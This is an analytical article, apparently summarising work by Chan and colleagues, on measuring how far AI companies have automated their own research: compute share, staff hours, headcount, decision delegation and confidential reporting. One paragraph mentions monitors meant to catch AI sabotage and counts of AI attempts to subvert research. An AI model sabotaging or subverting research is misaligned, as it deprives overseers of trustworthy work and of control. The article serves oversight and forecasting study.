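| Tests of AI research skills | AI matches the company's researchers at choosing problems as well as at coding | Test questions in the training data |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Adding people to an AI team no longer improves the results | Inexpert participants, or tasks with unusually clear scores |
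| Compute efficiency | Yearly gains grow, for example from threefold to ninefold, and keep growing as models improve | Methods that work better only because training runs are larger |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains rise with each model and agree with trials | Enthusiasm for new tools |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Staff adopt AI's recommendations on training runs and compute almost unchanged, with no loss of quality | Busy staff approving what they have not read |
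| Researcher time | Hours spent on research and on supervising AI both fall for each improvement | A change in the company's priorities |
| Headcount | Progress holds or speeds up with fewer researchers | Funding cuts while earlier work is still paying off |
| Compute distribution | Internal agents take a growing share, and research speeds up with it | Cheaper training, or more monitoring |
| Capital share of spending | Compute replaces labour while training budgets grow no faster than before | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
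| AI permission lists | AI may start large training runs without human approval | Rules that differ from what people actually do |

Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from writing code to prompting and checking agents as strong evidence of automation. But a researcher who spends all day checking agents is still directing them, so this shift alone does not show that people are leaving the research loop. They would be leaving it only if the hours of checking per improvement also fell, without the results getting worse. Software that classifies activity on researchers' screens could measure how they spend their time, though it would miss ideas they have away from the screen and would raise privacy concerns.

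The capital share is compute spending divided by all research spending. A company that spends $300 million on compute and $100 million on everything else has a share of 75%. If it triples its compute budget to train a larger model and changes nothing else, the share rises to 90%, though no AI has taken over any work. A breakdown of compute use would distinguish this from automation, which should increase the fraction going to internal agents. The breakdown would have to separate agents that do research from those that monitor it, because monitoring could be miscounted as automated research. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

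AI companies may keep hiring for a long time even as they automate more of their research, because AI makes each person more valuable while people remain the bottleneck. A growing staff would therefore not show that the trigger was far off. Faster progress with a shrinking staff would be much stronger evidence that it had arrived.

The other four metrics concern oversight: tests of whether monitors catch sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, records of defects in AI's work, and counts of attempts to subvert research. They mostly measure whether automation is safe, but the defect records could also help identify the trigger. If human-reviewed work contained at least as many serious errors as similar unreviewed work, the review would be adding little, and a company could remove it without slowing down.

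Outsiders can already estimate some of this information, such as headcount from professional networking sites and compute use from public spending. The most informative data, on compute allocation and major decisions, are also the most commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such totals could show that the field was accelerating, but assessing a forecast that one project will pull ahead requires figures for each company. An auditor could see those figures privately and publish only a verdict and its date. Even that would make the next comparison of rivals' scores far more informative, because the dates on which they automated are among the main gaps in the present evidence.
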